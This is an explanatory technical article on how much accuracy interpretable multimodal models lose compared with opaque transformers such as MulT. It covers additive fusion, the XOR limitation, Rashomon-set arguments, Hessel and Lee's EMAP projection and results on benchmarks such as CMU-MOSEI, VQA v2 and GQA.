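# How much accuracy do interpretable-by-design multimodal models lose against high-capacity transformers?

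## What is being compared?

Multimodal machine learning trains one model on several kinds of input, such as a video review and its transcript, or a chest X-ray and the patient's blood tests. The best models are mostly neural networks that turn each input into long lists of numbers, combine the lists over many layers and return an answer. A doctor can't look up a number in the network that shows whether the answer came mainly from the X-ray or the blood tests.

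Some researchers therefore build multimodal models that show how they reach each prediction. The final score might be a sum of one term for the X-ray, one for the blood tests and one for the two in combination, so anyone can see what each contributed. This restriction could make a model less accurate, because it rules out patterns that an unrestricted network could learn. Whether it does, and by how much, depends a good deal on which opaque model is used for comparison and on exactly what the transparent model makes visible.

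### Modalities, encoders and fusion

A modality is one kind of input, such as text, images, sound or laboratory values. *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Liang, Zadeh and Morency, 2022), a survey of the field, arranges modalities along a spectrum from raw (close to the sensor) to abstract (further from it). A microphone recording is raw, and its transcript is more abstract. The two count as separate modalities even though they come from the same event.

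Text, sound and images have such different structures that each usually gets its own encoder, the part of a model that turns one raw input into a vector of numbers. Fusion is the step that combines the vectors. Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, write the usual arrangement as three functions in sequence:

eᵢ = Eᵢ(mᵢ),  x = F(e₁, …, eₙ),  ŷ = H(x)

Here mᵢ is the i-th modality, Eᵢ is its encoder, F is the fusion step, and H is a prediction head that converts the fused vector x into the answer ŷ. Many transparent designs change F but not the encoders.

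When a reviewer says "Well, that was a masterpiece" in a flat, weary voice, a human listener hears sarcasm because the tone contradicts the words. Late fusion gives each modality its own predictor and merges only their outputs. On a scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive), the text predictor might return +2 and the sound predictor −1, and their sum, +1, would rate the remark as mild praise. Early fusion joins the inputs at the start, typically by concatenating them, so that every later calculation can use words and tone together. Many systems take an intermediate approach, encoding each modality separately and then fusing the vectors.

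Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, draw a more precise distinction than "early" versus "late" fusion. A model is additive if its score splits into f₁(text) + f₂(sound), which makes it an ensemble of single-modality classifiers. In such a model, a flat voice changes the score by the same amount whatever the words are. In sarcasm, however, the effect of the voice depends on the words. A flat voice reverses the meaning of "that was a masterpiece" but barely changes that of "it runs for two hours". A cross-modal interaction is an effect that no sum of single-modality terms can reproduce. Liang and colleagues give a simple formula that can include one, w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃(x₁ × x₂), where the product term lets the tone change how much the words count, and in which direction.

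It is easy to overestimate how often interactions matter, because both modalities can affect a prediction, and one can even settle the meaning of the other, without any interaction in the strict sense. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind one of the benchmarks below, gives the example of a speaker who says "this movie was different". The words alone are ambiguous, but a strong frown makes them negative. An additive model can represent this well, since the words contribute roughly zero and the frown contributes something below zero.

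The labels "early" and "late" fusion do not determine whether a model is additive. A late-fusion model is not additive if it passes its joined outputs through further non-linear layers. Liang and colleagues, citing Hessel and Lee, note that an early-fusion model may not learn any interactions even though it can.

### MulT, the usual opaque baseline

A transformer is a neural network whose core operation is attention. For each element of a sequence, the network computes weights for other elements and takes their weighted average. In self-attention those other elements come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention they come from a different one. For example, cross-attention can compute, for each word of a review, a weighted average over moments in the sound recording.

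*Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes MulT, the Multimodal Transformer, which is built around cross-attention and has become the most common opaque baseline in work on transparent fusion. MulT was designed for speech on video, where text, sound and facial measurements come at different rates and a frown may relate to a word spoken earlier. Previous systems mostly began by averaging the sound and facial measurements over each word. MulT can skip that step, although researchers often run it on word-aligned data too.

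The network starts from prepared features rather than from raw video. These are a 300-number vector for each word, 35 measurements of facial muscle movement per frame and 74 acoustic measurements such as pitch. A convolution over neighbouring time steps brings all three streams to a common width of 40 numbers per step, and the network adds a code for position in time. Six crossmodal transformers follow, one for each ordered pair of modalities (sound to text, text to sound and so on). Each is a stack of four blocks, and the core of every block is

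Y = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from the target modality, such as text, and the keys K and values V come from the source modality, such as sound. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of word and moment of sound. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Row i of Y is an average of the sound's value vectors, weighted by their relevance to word i. In the sarcastic review, the vector for "masterpiece" can include information from the moment when the voice goes flat.

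Each target modality has two streams, each enriched by one of the other modalities. For each target, MulT joins the two streams and runs the result through a self-attention transformer. Fully connected layers then make the prediction from the last element of each sequence.

MulT is opaque because no quantity in it equals the voice's contribution to the score, even though all its attention weights can be inspected. Tsai and colleagues plotted some of these weights and found that words such as "movie" and "disappointing" lined up with marked changes of facial expression. But such a plot covers only one layer of one of the six crossmodal transformers. Skip connections carry information around the attention step, and later layers mix all three streams again. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review of explanation methods for attention-based models, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025)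 judge that cross-attention layers remain difficult to interpret and that researchers have yet to examine skip connections thoroughly.

An opaque model can be small. Tsai and colleagues kept MulT to around 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to match the earlier models in their comparison. Current pretrained models have billions. MulT's capacity comes from its ability to relate any part of one modality to any part of another, with no constraint that separates their contributions. If a transparent model matches MulT's accuracy, it has matched a small model with this flexibility, but the result doesn't show how it would compare with a large pretrained system.

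### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

Another way to get an explanation is to train the opaque model as usual and analyse it afterwards. Kibria and colleagues call such methods "post-hoc" and models that are interpretable by design "ante-hoc". LIME, a popular post-hoc method, alters an input many times, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to those changes. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Neither method changes the trained network, so neither reduces its accuracy. The question of an accuracy gap therefore applies only to models whose explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

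A transparent model's real competitor is therefore an opaque model explained with LIME or SHAP. The main advantage of a built-in explanation is fidelity. A post-hoc explanation approximates the network and may misdescribe it, whereas the terms summed in an additive model are the calculation itself. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2020) also argue in *Multimodal Routing* that LIME, SHAP and similar methods detect what single modalities contribute but miss what their combinations contribute. That is a fair criticism of the standard versions, though some extensions of SHAP score pairs of features.

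Most researchers nevertheless use post-hoc methods. Kibria and colleagues selected 55 publications, nearly all from 2020 to early 2024, and describe only six as ante-hoc. Even that count is generous, because one of the six, a model that grades atrophy in a region of the brain, feeds features from an opaque image transformer into an interpretable classifier for tabular data.

### Two kinds of transparency

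A model like the brain-scan grader is only partly interpretable, and it matters a great deal which part that is.

With transparent fusion, a reader can see how much each modality and each combination of modalities contributed, though the encoders may remain opaque. Multimodal Routing, for example, adjusts the links between features and labels for every input. Its score for each label is the sum of seven contributions: three from text, sound and face alone, three from pairs, and one from all three together. The model that Xin and colleagues propose computes a weighted sum of predictions from several sub-networks, and its training encourages each one to capture a different kind of interaction. For the sarcastic review, a model of this type might show that its negative verdict came mainly from text and sound in combination, but not what in the voice mattered or whether the encoder had responded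 to sarcasm or to a poor microphone.

A model does not qualify just because its numbers are readable. In *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*, Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018) proposed a fusion network whose connection strengths anyone can plot, and they described it as highly interpretable. Tsai and colleagues object in the routing paper that this network does not separate the contributions of single modalities from those of their combinations. Their objection is a good one under the definition of transparent fusion above.

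A transparent representation also makes the combined quantities readable. The model works with named entries such as "word of praise", "flat pitch" or "frown" instead of a vector of unnamed numbers, and ideally combines them by a rule or formula that a person can follow. Concept-based models are the main example. Kibria and colleagues describe one, the Concept Transformer of Rigotti and colleagues, in which parts of an image attend to a list of concepts that people supply.

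The two kinds of transparency constrain a model very differently. Transparent fusion restricts only how vectors combine, and sometimes barely restricts that. The seven features in Multimodal Routing come from MulT encoders, and the term for all three modalities has access to everything MulT has. The two models can compute much the same things, so the accuracy gap between them should be small. A transparent representation discards whatever its vocabulary lacks. If no concept on the list stands for a weary voice, no later step can recover it, and the model classifies the sarcastic review as praise. A larger gap would be unsurprising here, though its size must depend on how well the list suits the task. A finding of "no loss of accuracy" for transparent fusion is therefore very weak evidence about concepts, trees or formulas.

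### Scores, gaps and matched comparisons

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positive cases that it finds). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Researchers use F1 and AUROC because accuracy can make a poor model look good when one label is rare. For example, if 90% of clips are not sad, a model that never predicts "sad" is 90% accurate but has an F1 of zero for sadness.

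The accuracy gap is the opaque model's score minus the transparent model's score on the same test:

G = S(opaque) − S(transparent)

G is measured in points, each one hundredth of the scale. For example, if the opaque model scored 80 and the transparent one 79, G would be 1 point. A negative G means the transparent model performed better. Measures where lower is better, such as the mean absolute error of a sentiment rating, require reversing the subtraction.

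Points can mislead, and it helps to look at errors as well. Write e for a model's error rate, with o for opaque and t for transparent. The relative rise in error is

(eₜ − eₒ) / eₒ

If accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, errors rise from 20 to 21 per hundred, an increase of 5%. If it falls from 98% to 97%, errors rise from 2 to 3 per hundred, an increase of 50%. Someone who has to deal with the consequences of each mistake would consider the first loss small and the second large. This relative increase is easy to interpret only for accuracy, because subtracting an F1 or AUROC score from 100 doesn't give the number of mistakes per hundred. Gaps averaged across metrics are also hard to interpret, since a point of seven-class accuracy, a point of F1 and a point of AUROC measure different things.

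The accuracy gap between two models measures the effect of transparency only if they differ in nothing else. In a matched comparison, both models have the same encoders, data, splits (the division into training, validation and test cases) and tuning effort. If the transparent model gets newer word vectors than the opaque one, it may score higher because of those vectors rather than its fusion method. If its designers tune it for weeks but run the opaque baseline once with default settings, the gap will shrink or change sign.

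Published comparisons tend to meet only some of these conditions. For Multimodal Routing, Tsai and colleagues used the same kinds of prepared features as the MulT paper and followed its splits, but they gave their MulT encoders seven layers where the original had four blocks. The extra depth may favour routing or have no effect, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the routing. In the MulT paper, Tsai and colleagues held the number of parameters roughly equal across all models, which is a sensible control, but they could still have tuned some models more than others.

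### The benchmarks

Seven datasets recur in the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Modalities | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | Rate the sentiment of a spoken opinion from −3 to +3 | 2,199 clips from 93 videos | Text, sound, face | Two- and seven-class accuracy, F1 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Rate sentiment on the same scale; detect six emotions | 23,453 sentences from 3,228 videos | Text, sound, face | Two- and seven-class accuracy, F1 |
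| IEMOCAP | Detect emotions in acted dialogue | About 10,000 segments, 12 hours | Text, sound, video | Accuracy and F1 for each emotion |
| MIMIC-IV | Predict clinical outcomes, such as death in hospital | 364,627 patients, 94,458 intensive-care stays | Hospital records, with linkable notes and chest X-rays | AUROC, accuracy, F1 |
| ADNI | Tell Alzheimer's disease from milder impairment and normal ageing | Over 2,000 participants; most papers use a subset | Brain scans, genetic data, clinical tests | Accuracy, F1, AUROC |
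| VQA v2 | Answer open questions about photographs | About 1.1 million questions, 200,000 images | Image, text | Accuracy against ten human answers |
| GQA | Answer multi-step questions about images | About 22 million questions, 113,000 images | Image, text | Accuracy |

CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI both consist of YouTube monologues. For CMU-MOSI, Zadeh and colleagues cut the videos into clips that each express one opinion, about four seconds and twelve words long on average, and labeled each clip with the mean of five crowd workers' ratings. CMU-MOSEI is about ten times as large, with three raters per sentence, 1,000 speakers and 250 topics. Reviews of any kind make up 16.2% of its videos, according to the 2018 paper by Zadeh and colleagues, so the MulT paper's description of it as a set of movie reviews is inaccurate. Two-class accuracy on either dataset depends on whether neutral clips are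 dropped or counted as non-negative, and papers differ on this, so a gap between two models is meaningful only if both are scored by the same rule.

IEMOCAP is a collection of scenes in which pairs of actors improvise or follow scripts. According to the University of Southern California's *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, the scripts were chosen specifically to elicit emotional expression. The dataset has only ten speakers. The MulT and Multimodal Routing papers both keep four of its emotion labels (happy, sad, angry and neutral) and treat each as a separate yes-or-no question.

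MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has no fixed test, and each research team picks its own patients, inputs and outcome. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, warn that linking the records to other datasets can bias the sample. For instance, the linkable chest X-rays cover only 2011 to 2016 and only patients who came in through the emergency department. The database also grew from 299,712 patients in version 2.2 to 364,627 in version 3.0. Two papers' scores on MIMIC-IV may therefore describe different patients and prediction tasks, so only accuracy gaps between models in the same paper are safe to interpret. The same caution applies to the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study whose participants did not all undergo the same scans and tests.

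People wrote the questions in VQA v2, one of the two visual question answering datasets, and an answer earns full credit if at least three of ten annotators gave it. A program generated the questions in GQA, the other dataset, from structured descriptions of the objects in each image and the relations between them. Every GQA question therefore comes with the steps that lead to its answer, which makes the dataset a natural test for models that are transparent because people can read their chain of operations.

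## Why might transparency cost accuracy, and on which tasks?

Every transparent design rules out some models, but this lowers accuracy only if one of those models predicts better than any the design allows and training would have found it.

### The argument for a cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability and treat it simply as a constraint on learning. They take a family H of models that a training procedure can choose from, and a smaller family Hᵢ containing those that somebody judges interpretable. Write R(h) for the error rate of model h on new cases, and R\*(H) for the lowest error rate in the family H. Since every member of Hᵢ also belongs to H,

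R\*(H) ≤ R\*(Hᵢ)

The best interpretable model can at most match the accuracy of the best model overall. This is true for any definition of "interpretable", such as shallow decision trees or sums of single-modality terms.

Many researchers have believed the stronger claim that every gain in interpretability reduces accuracy. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a well-known chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

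The inequality supports a much weaker claim than the chart does. It is consistent with no loss in accuracy. It also compares only the best model in each family, while training on a limited number of examples usually produces a worse one. And it applies only if one family contains the other. A transparent model with newer word vectors than MulT is not a special case of MulT, so it could score higher without contradicting the inequality.

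### Approximation and estimation error

The error rate of a trained model ĥ splits into two parts:

R(ĥ) = R\*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R\*(H)]

R\*(H) is the approximation error, the share of cases that even the best model in the family gets wrong. The bracketed term is the estimation error, the extra mistakes from choosing a model on a limited sample. A constraint can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error because a smaller family has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample (overfitting).

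The accuracy gap G can change with the amount of training data, even when the task and the two designs stay the same. Suppose the best model in an opaque family has an error rate of 10% and the best in a transparent family has 13%. With 2,000 training examples, the opaque model might have an error rate of 18% and the transparent one 17%, so G would be −1 point. With a million examples, they might reach 10.2% and 13.1%, and G would be 2.9 points.

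Dziugaite and colleagues use standard results from learning theory to make this more precise. If training finds the model with the fewest errors on the sample, its estimation error is at most twice the largest difference between training and test error anywhere in the family. With high probability that difference is at most of the order of

√(d / m)

where m is the number of training examples and d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. When m is far larger than d, both families have almost no estimation error, and any difference in approximation error shows up as a cost of transparency. When m is moderate, the constraint may pay for itself or even raise accuracy.

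This gives a rough prediction for the benchmarks. CMU-MOSI has far fewer clips than MulT has parameters, so a constraint could easily improve accuracy there. GQA has millions of questions, so a transparent model should lose accuracy on it from any pattern the model cannot express. The prediction is rough because the bounds are very loose for neural networks, and because pretraining and regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated fits) also reduce overfitting in opaque models.

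Smaller model families generally have less estimation error, but a larger family can have less if it contains a nearly perfect model, because its estimation error can then shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). With 100,000 examples and ignoring constants, an opaque family with d = 1,000 that can fit the task almost perfectly has a bound of 0.01, while a transparent family with d = 100 that cannot has a bound of about 0.03. The transparent family then has both a higher approximation error and a higher bound on its estimation error. The argument that transparency reduces accuracy is therefore strongest for tasks that some model can solve almost perfectly.

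An interpretable model may also be very hard to find, even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of learning a formula with three clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". A person can read such a formula, but no fast algorithm can reliably learn one in this form unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The problem becomes easy if the learner may return a much longer equivalent formula. Transparency here doesn't limit what the model can express, but it may greatly increase the computation needed to learn it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

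### Many good models, and the role of noise

Rudin's 2018 paper is the best-known attack on the idea that transparency must reduce accuracy, a trade-off Rudin calls a myth. Its examples mostly involve structured data with meaningful features. When Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They made larger improvements by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. In another example, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors.

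Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. It contains every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f in H : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L is the training error and f̂ is the model that minimises it. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

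Comparing how well standard algorithms perform can give some idea of the size of the Rashomon set without a search. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that when many of these algorithms perform similarly on a dataset without overfitting, a large Rashomon set may be the reason. They also define the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of a family of models that belongs to the set. On 52 public datasets, they increased the complexity of decision trees or polynomials step by step. The error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity only lowered the ratio. The study used small models on tabular data, so it makes the argument plausible for multimodal networks but does not test it on them.

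In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the fact that so many datasets allow many good models to noise in the labels, meaning randomness in the outcome that no input could predict. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between training and test performance. An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler family of models. A larger fraction of the models in that family score close to the best, which the researchers confirmed on 19 datasets. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the argument holds even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst would still have to simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

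Noise also reduces the measured gap in a more direct way. If each test label flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else, a model with true error rate e has a measured error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Label noise can hide a real difference between two models by shrinking the measured gap. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% have measured error rates of 27.5% and 30%, which reduces the gap from 5 points to 2.5. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates of 8.0% to 38.5% label noise in real datasets, which would shrink a gap by 16% to 77% if the flips were random.

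The argument is much weaker on tasks with little noise, as Rudin (2025) accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The paper separates problems in which the outcome is partly random given the input from problems in which the input determines the label, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin places computer vision and language in the second group, and notes that very complex networks dominate there and that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent.

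The multimodal benchmarks differ in how noisy their labels are. Death in hospital, a common target on MIMIC-IV, is noisy because two patients with nearly identical records can have different outcomes. GQA has almost no noise because a program generates its answers. Sentiment is in between, as raters disagree about many clips. If interpretable models lose less accuracy on noisier tasks, the loss should be smallest for clinical prediction and largest for questions about images.

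Transparent vision models need not be less accurate. In 2018 Rudin described image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and reported that they were approximately as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites similar cases as evidence that deep networks for vision have Rashomon sets too. But these classifiers keep most of the original network and add a readable layer at the end, so they show only that a mild constraint can have little effect on accuracy. A stricter one could still reduce it substantially.

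Later measurements on tabular data mostly find that interpretable models are slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where random forests beat the main transparent method by a modest but not negligible margin, on average less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUROC. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves. The paper also built a predictor from the black box's SHAP explanations, which scored 0.895, and concludes that an opaque model with explanations loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

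An interpretable model can lose accuracy more because it has few components than because it is interpretable. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) presents a model with 14 to 28 times fewer components than its strongest competitors and slightly lower accuracy. Of those competitors, only the explainable boosting machine, which is also interpretable, was more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

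Other researchers question the benefit of interpretable models rather than the loss of accuracy. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises two such studies. Herm and colleagues found that people perceived a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable, and Bell and colleagues found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes in two areas of public policy. If they are right, even a small loss of accuracy is harder to justify.

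### What a sum of single-modality terms cannot compute

The simplest form of transparency for multimodal models is additivity. An additive model loses accuracy only where the answer depends on an interaction between modalities. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

A crude sarcasm detector has this form. Let t be 1 if the words praise the film and 0 if they criticise it, let v be 1 if the voice is warm and 0 if it is flat, and let the label be 1 when words and voice clash. Suppose an additive model answers 1 exactly when f(t) + g(v) exceeds a threshold c. To get every case right it must satisfy four conditions:

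f(1) + g(0) > c  (praise, flat voice)
f(0) + g(1) > c  (criticism, warm voice)
f(0) + g(0) ≤ c  (criticism, flat voice)
f(1) + g(1) ≤ c  (praise, warm voice)

Adding the two upper lines gives f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) > 2c, but adding the two lower lines shows that the same sum is ≤ 2c. No choice of f, g and c satisfies both inequalities, so better encoders cannot help, and an additive model can get at most three of the four cases right.

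There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations of two bits, t and v. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee count 14 that an additive model can fit perfectly, all except XOR and its negation. The 14 include "and", because t + v > 1.5 holds only when both bits are 1. Strictly speaking, "and" contains an interaction, since the effect of t on the output depends on v. The sum t + v doesn't match the numerical values of "and", but applying the threshold still classifies every case correctly. Accuracy depends only on those classifications, so a model can leave out an interaction without losing any accuracy.

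Additive models do much worse with more variables. With two bits per modality, Hessel and Lee found that non-trivial functions were still often additive. With three, they sampled more than 5 million random logical circuits, and an additive model could fit none of them perfectly. This is because a thresholded sum fails if any two texts and any two images form the XOR pattern, and the number of such sets to check rises from one with one bit per modality to 36 with two bits and 784 with three.

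A model that can't fit a function perfectly may still fit most of it, so Hessel and Lee also measured how well additive models approximate 10,000 random circuits at each size. The additive models' AUROC dropped quickly as variables were added, while an unrestricted model fitted every circuit perfectly. All of these tests used the full table of inputs for both training and scoring, so the whole loss came from approximation error rather than overfitting. Random circuits are a harsh test, because a real task may involve thousands of variables and still have a simple, mostly additive solution.

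### EMAP: removing the interactions from a trained model

Hessel and Lee's empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) tests whether an opaque model's accuracy depends on interactions. Given a trained model f, it finds the additive predictions closest to those of f. For a test set of N text-image pairs, it works as follows.

1. Run f on every text with every image, including the mismatched pairs, to get N² scores.
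2. For each text, average its scores over all N images.
3. For each image, average its scores over all N texts.
4. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the mean of all N² scores.

As a formula, the new score of pair i is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The subtraction is needed because both averages include the model's overall level, which would otherwise count twice. With several classes, the procedure runs separately on each class's score. Hessel and Lee prove that, of all additive predictions, these have the smallest total squared distance from f over the N² pairs. EMAP needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

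It works for any two modalities, so take a test set of two spoken reviews. In one of them a flat voice says "that was a masterpiece", and in the other a warm voice says "it runs for two hours". A score above zero means that the model predicts a positive review. Running the model on all four combinations might give these scores:

| | Flat voice | Warm voice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That was a masterpiece" | −2 | +4 | 1 |
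| "It runs for two hours" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The original model contains an interaction, because changing the voice from flat to warm adds 6 to the first sentence's score but only 2 to the second's. After projection, the warm voice adds 4 for either sentence. The first review's score changes from −2 to 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the second's changes from +1 to 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Both predictions keep their sign, so removing the interaction does not change the accuracy.

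If a model has instead learned the XOR version of sarcasm, giving +1 to every clash and −1 to every match, each row and each column averages zero. EMAP then returns zero for every review, so the scores no longer distinguish clashes from matches.

Hessel and Lee ran a similar check on artificial data in which the label depended on the product of two sets of features. A neural network scored 99.0% before projection and 53.8% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

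### Where the interactions matter

The clearest losses on real data come from visual question answering. Hessel and Lee fine-tuned LXMERT, a pretrained transformer that encodes text and image regions separately before joining them through cross-attention. Projection lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% on VQA v2 and 18.1% on GQA, while text-only networks reach 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets. The additive version therefore kept some useful information, but apparently little more than the question alone provides.

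One would expect this from the tasks, since answering a question such as "What colour is the cup?" requires both the question and the image. Both datasets are also balanced so that a model cannot do well using only one modality. The modular question-answering systems that compete on these benchmarks still depend on both inputs.

Hessel and Lee then tested seven image-and-text tasks that nobody had balanced in this way. For each task, they trained several models that could use interactions between image and text, and projected the best one. They also trained a linear additive model on features from pretrained text and image encoders.

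| Task | Metric | Best interactive model | Same model after EMAP | Linear additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent of the post | AUROC | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Instagram: image-caption relation (I-SEM) | AUROC | 74.4 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| Instagram: image-caption relation (I-CTX) | AUROC | 81.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Twitter: image-text relation (T-VIS) | Weighted F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
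| Reddit: which post is more popular | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | AUROC | 75.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 | 76.1 |

On six of the seven tasks, projection changed the score by 0.4 points or less, and on one of those six the score rose. On these six tasks, the original model and its projection chose the same label in more than 95% of cases, so the models were already nearly additive. Only T-VIS showed a noticeable loss, of 2.4 F1 points. The best model on that task was a variant of LXMERT trained on top of a linear model's scores.

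On the larger Twitter sentiment task, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but its projection, which has no interactions, kept 4.6 of those points. Nearly all of the advantage must therefore come from something other than interactions, most likely non-linear effects within the text or within the image. A transparent model could include these effects too, since an additive model can use any function for each modality. The gap between an opaque model and a *linear* additive model is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring additivity.

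EMAP measures how much one trained model uses interactions on one dataset, not whether the task requires them. Hessel and Lee acknowledge this and suggest several reasons why a model might fail to use interactions that would help. Interactions may take far more data to learn than these tasks provide, or the encoders may be too weak to pick up the details that interact. Too little data could plausibly explain the Instagram results. Two of those tasks involve judging how an image relates to its caption, which a sum of separate image and text scores seems unable to capture, but the dataset has only about 1,300 posts. If people outperform the additive model, interactions might account for the difference.

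The large losses on VQA v2 and GQA show that LXMERT relied on interactions, but an additive model trained from scratch might do better than LXMERT's projection. EMAP also averages the model's scores over mismatched pairs, such as a question about a cup and a photograph of a ski slope, and those scores may be erratic. Neither possibility is likely to explain losses of 19 and 30 points on tasks where the question determines what to look for.

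### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

Other researchers measure interactions as information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two modalities carry about a label into four parts. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, describe them in terms of predictions. Redundancy (R) is the extent to which each modality alone and both together support the same prediction. Uniqueness (U₁ and U₂) is the extent to which one modality supports a prediction that the other does not. Synergy (S) is the extent to which the two together support a prediction that neither would support alone. The parts satisfy

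I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of one of the parts, and researchers have proposed several such definitions. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) defines redundancy for each example and solves for the other three parts.

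In XOR, neither bit alone helps predict the answer, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergy: 0.693 nats, or one bit. Additive models don't necessarily lose synergy, as the "or" function shows. Yang and colleagues give "or" a redundancy of 0.215 nats and a synergy of 0.347 nats, yet the additive rule t + v > 0.5, where t and v are the two bits, computes it perfectly. The decomposition finds synergy in "or" because the answer depends on the second bit when the first is 0. Additive models may therefore do well on a dataset with high synergy.

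When synergy is low, meaning that the modalities together carry hardly any information beyond their separate contributions, a model has little to gain from an elaborate fusion step. Yang and colleagues estimate a synergy of 0.00 nats for two-class sentiment on CMU-MOSEI, with 0.13 nats of redundancy and 0.22 unique to one of the two inputs (text, and video with sound). An older estimator gives a synergy of 0.03. Human raters, scoring each quantity from 0 to 5, gave synergy 1.03 and redundancy 3.27. On UR-Funny, a humour-detection dataset, synergy was the largest part at 0.24 nats, though the older estimator gave only 0.06. If these figures are about right, transparent fusion should lose very little accuracy on CMU-MOSEI, one of the benchmarks where researchers test it most, and a good result there would be little evidence of how it performs on humour detection.

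Like EMAP, these estimates come from trained models, so a low figure for a dataset may mean that the chosen model failed to capture the synergy. Yang and colleagues compared several fusion methods on the same clips from Kinetics-Sounds, a video dataset of actions such as playing the organ or ripping paper. The estimated synergy was about 0.03 nats for an additive ensemble and 0.12 for a model trained jointly on both modalities, and it ranged from 0.03 to 0.28 among the methods that fuse features.

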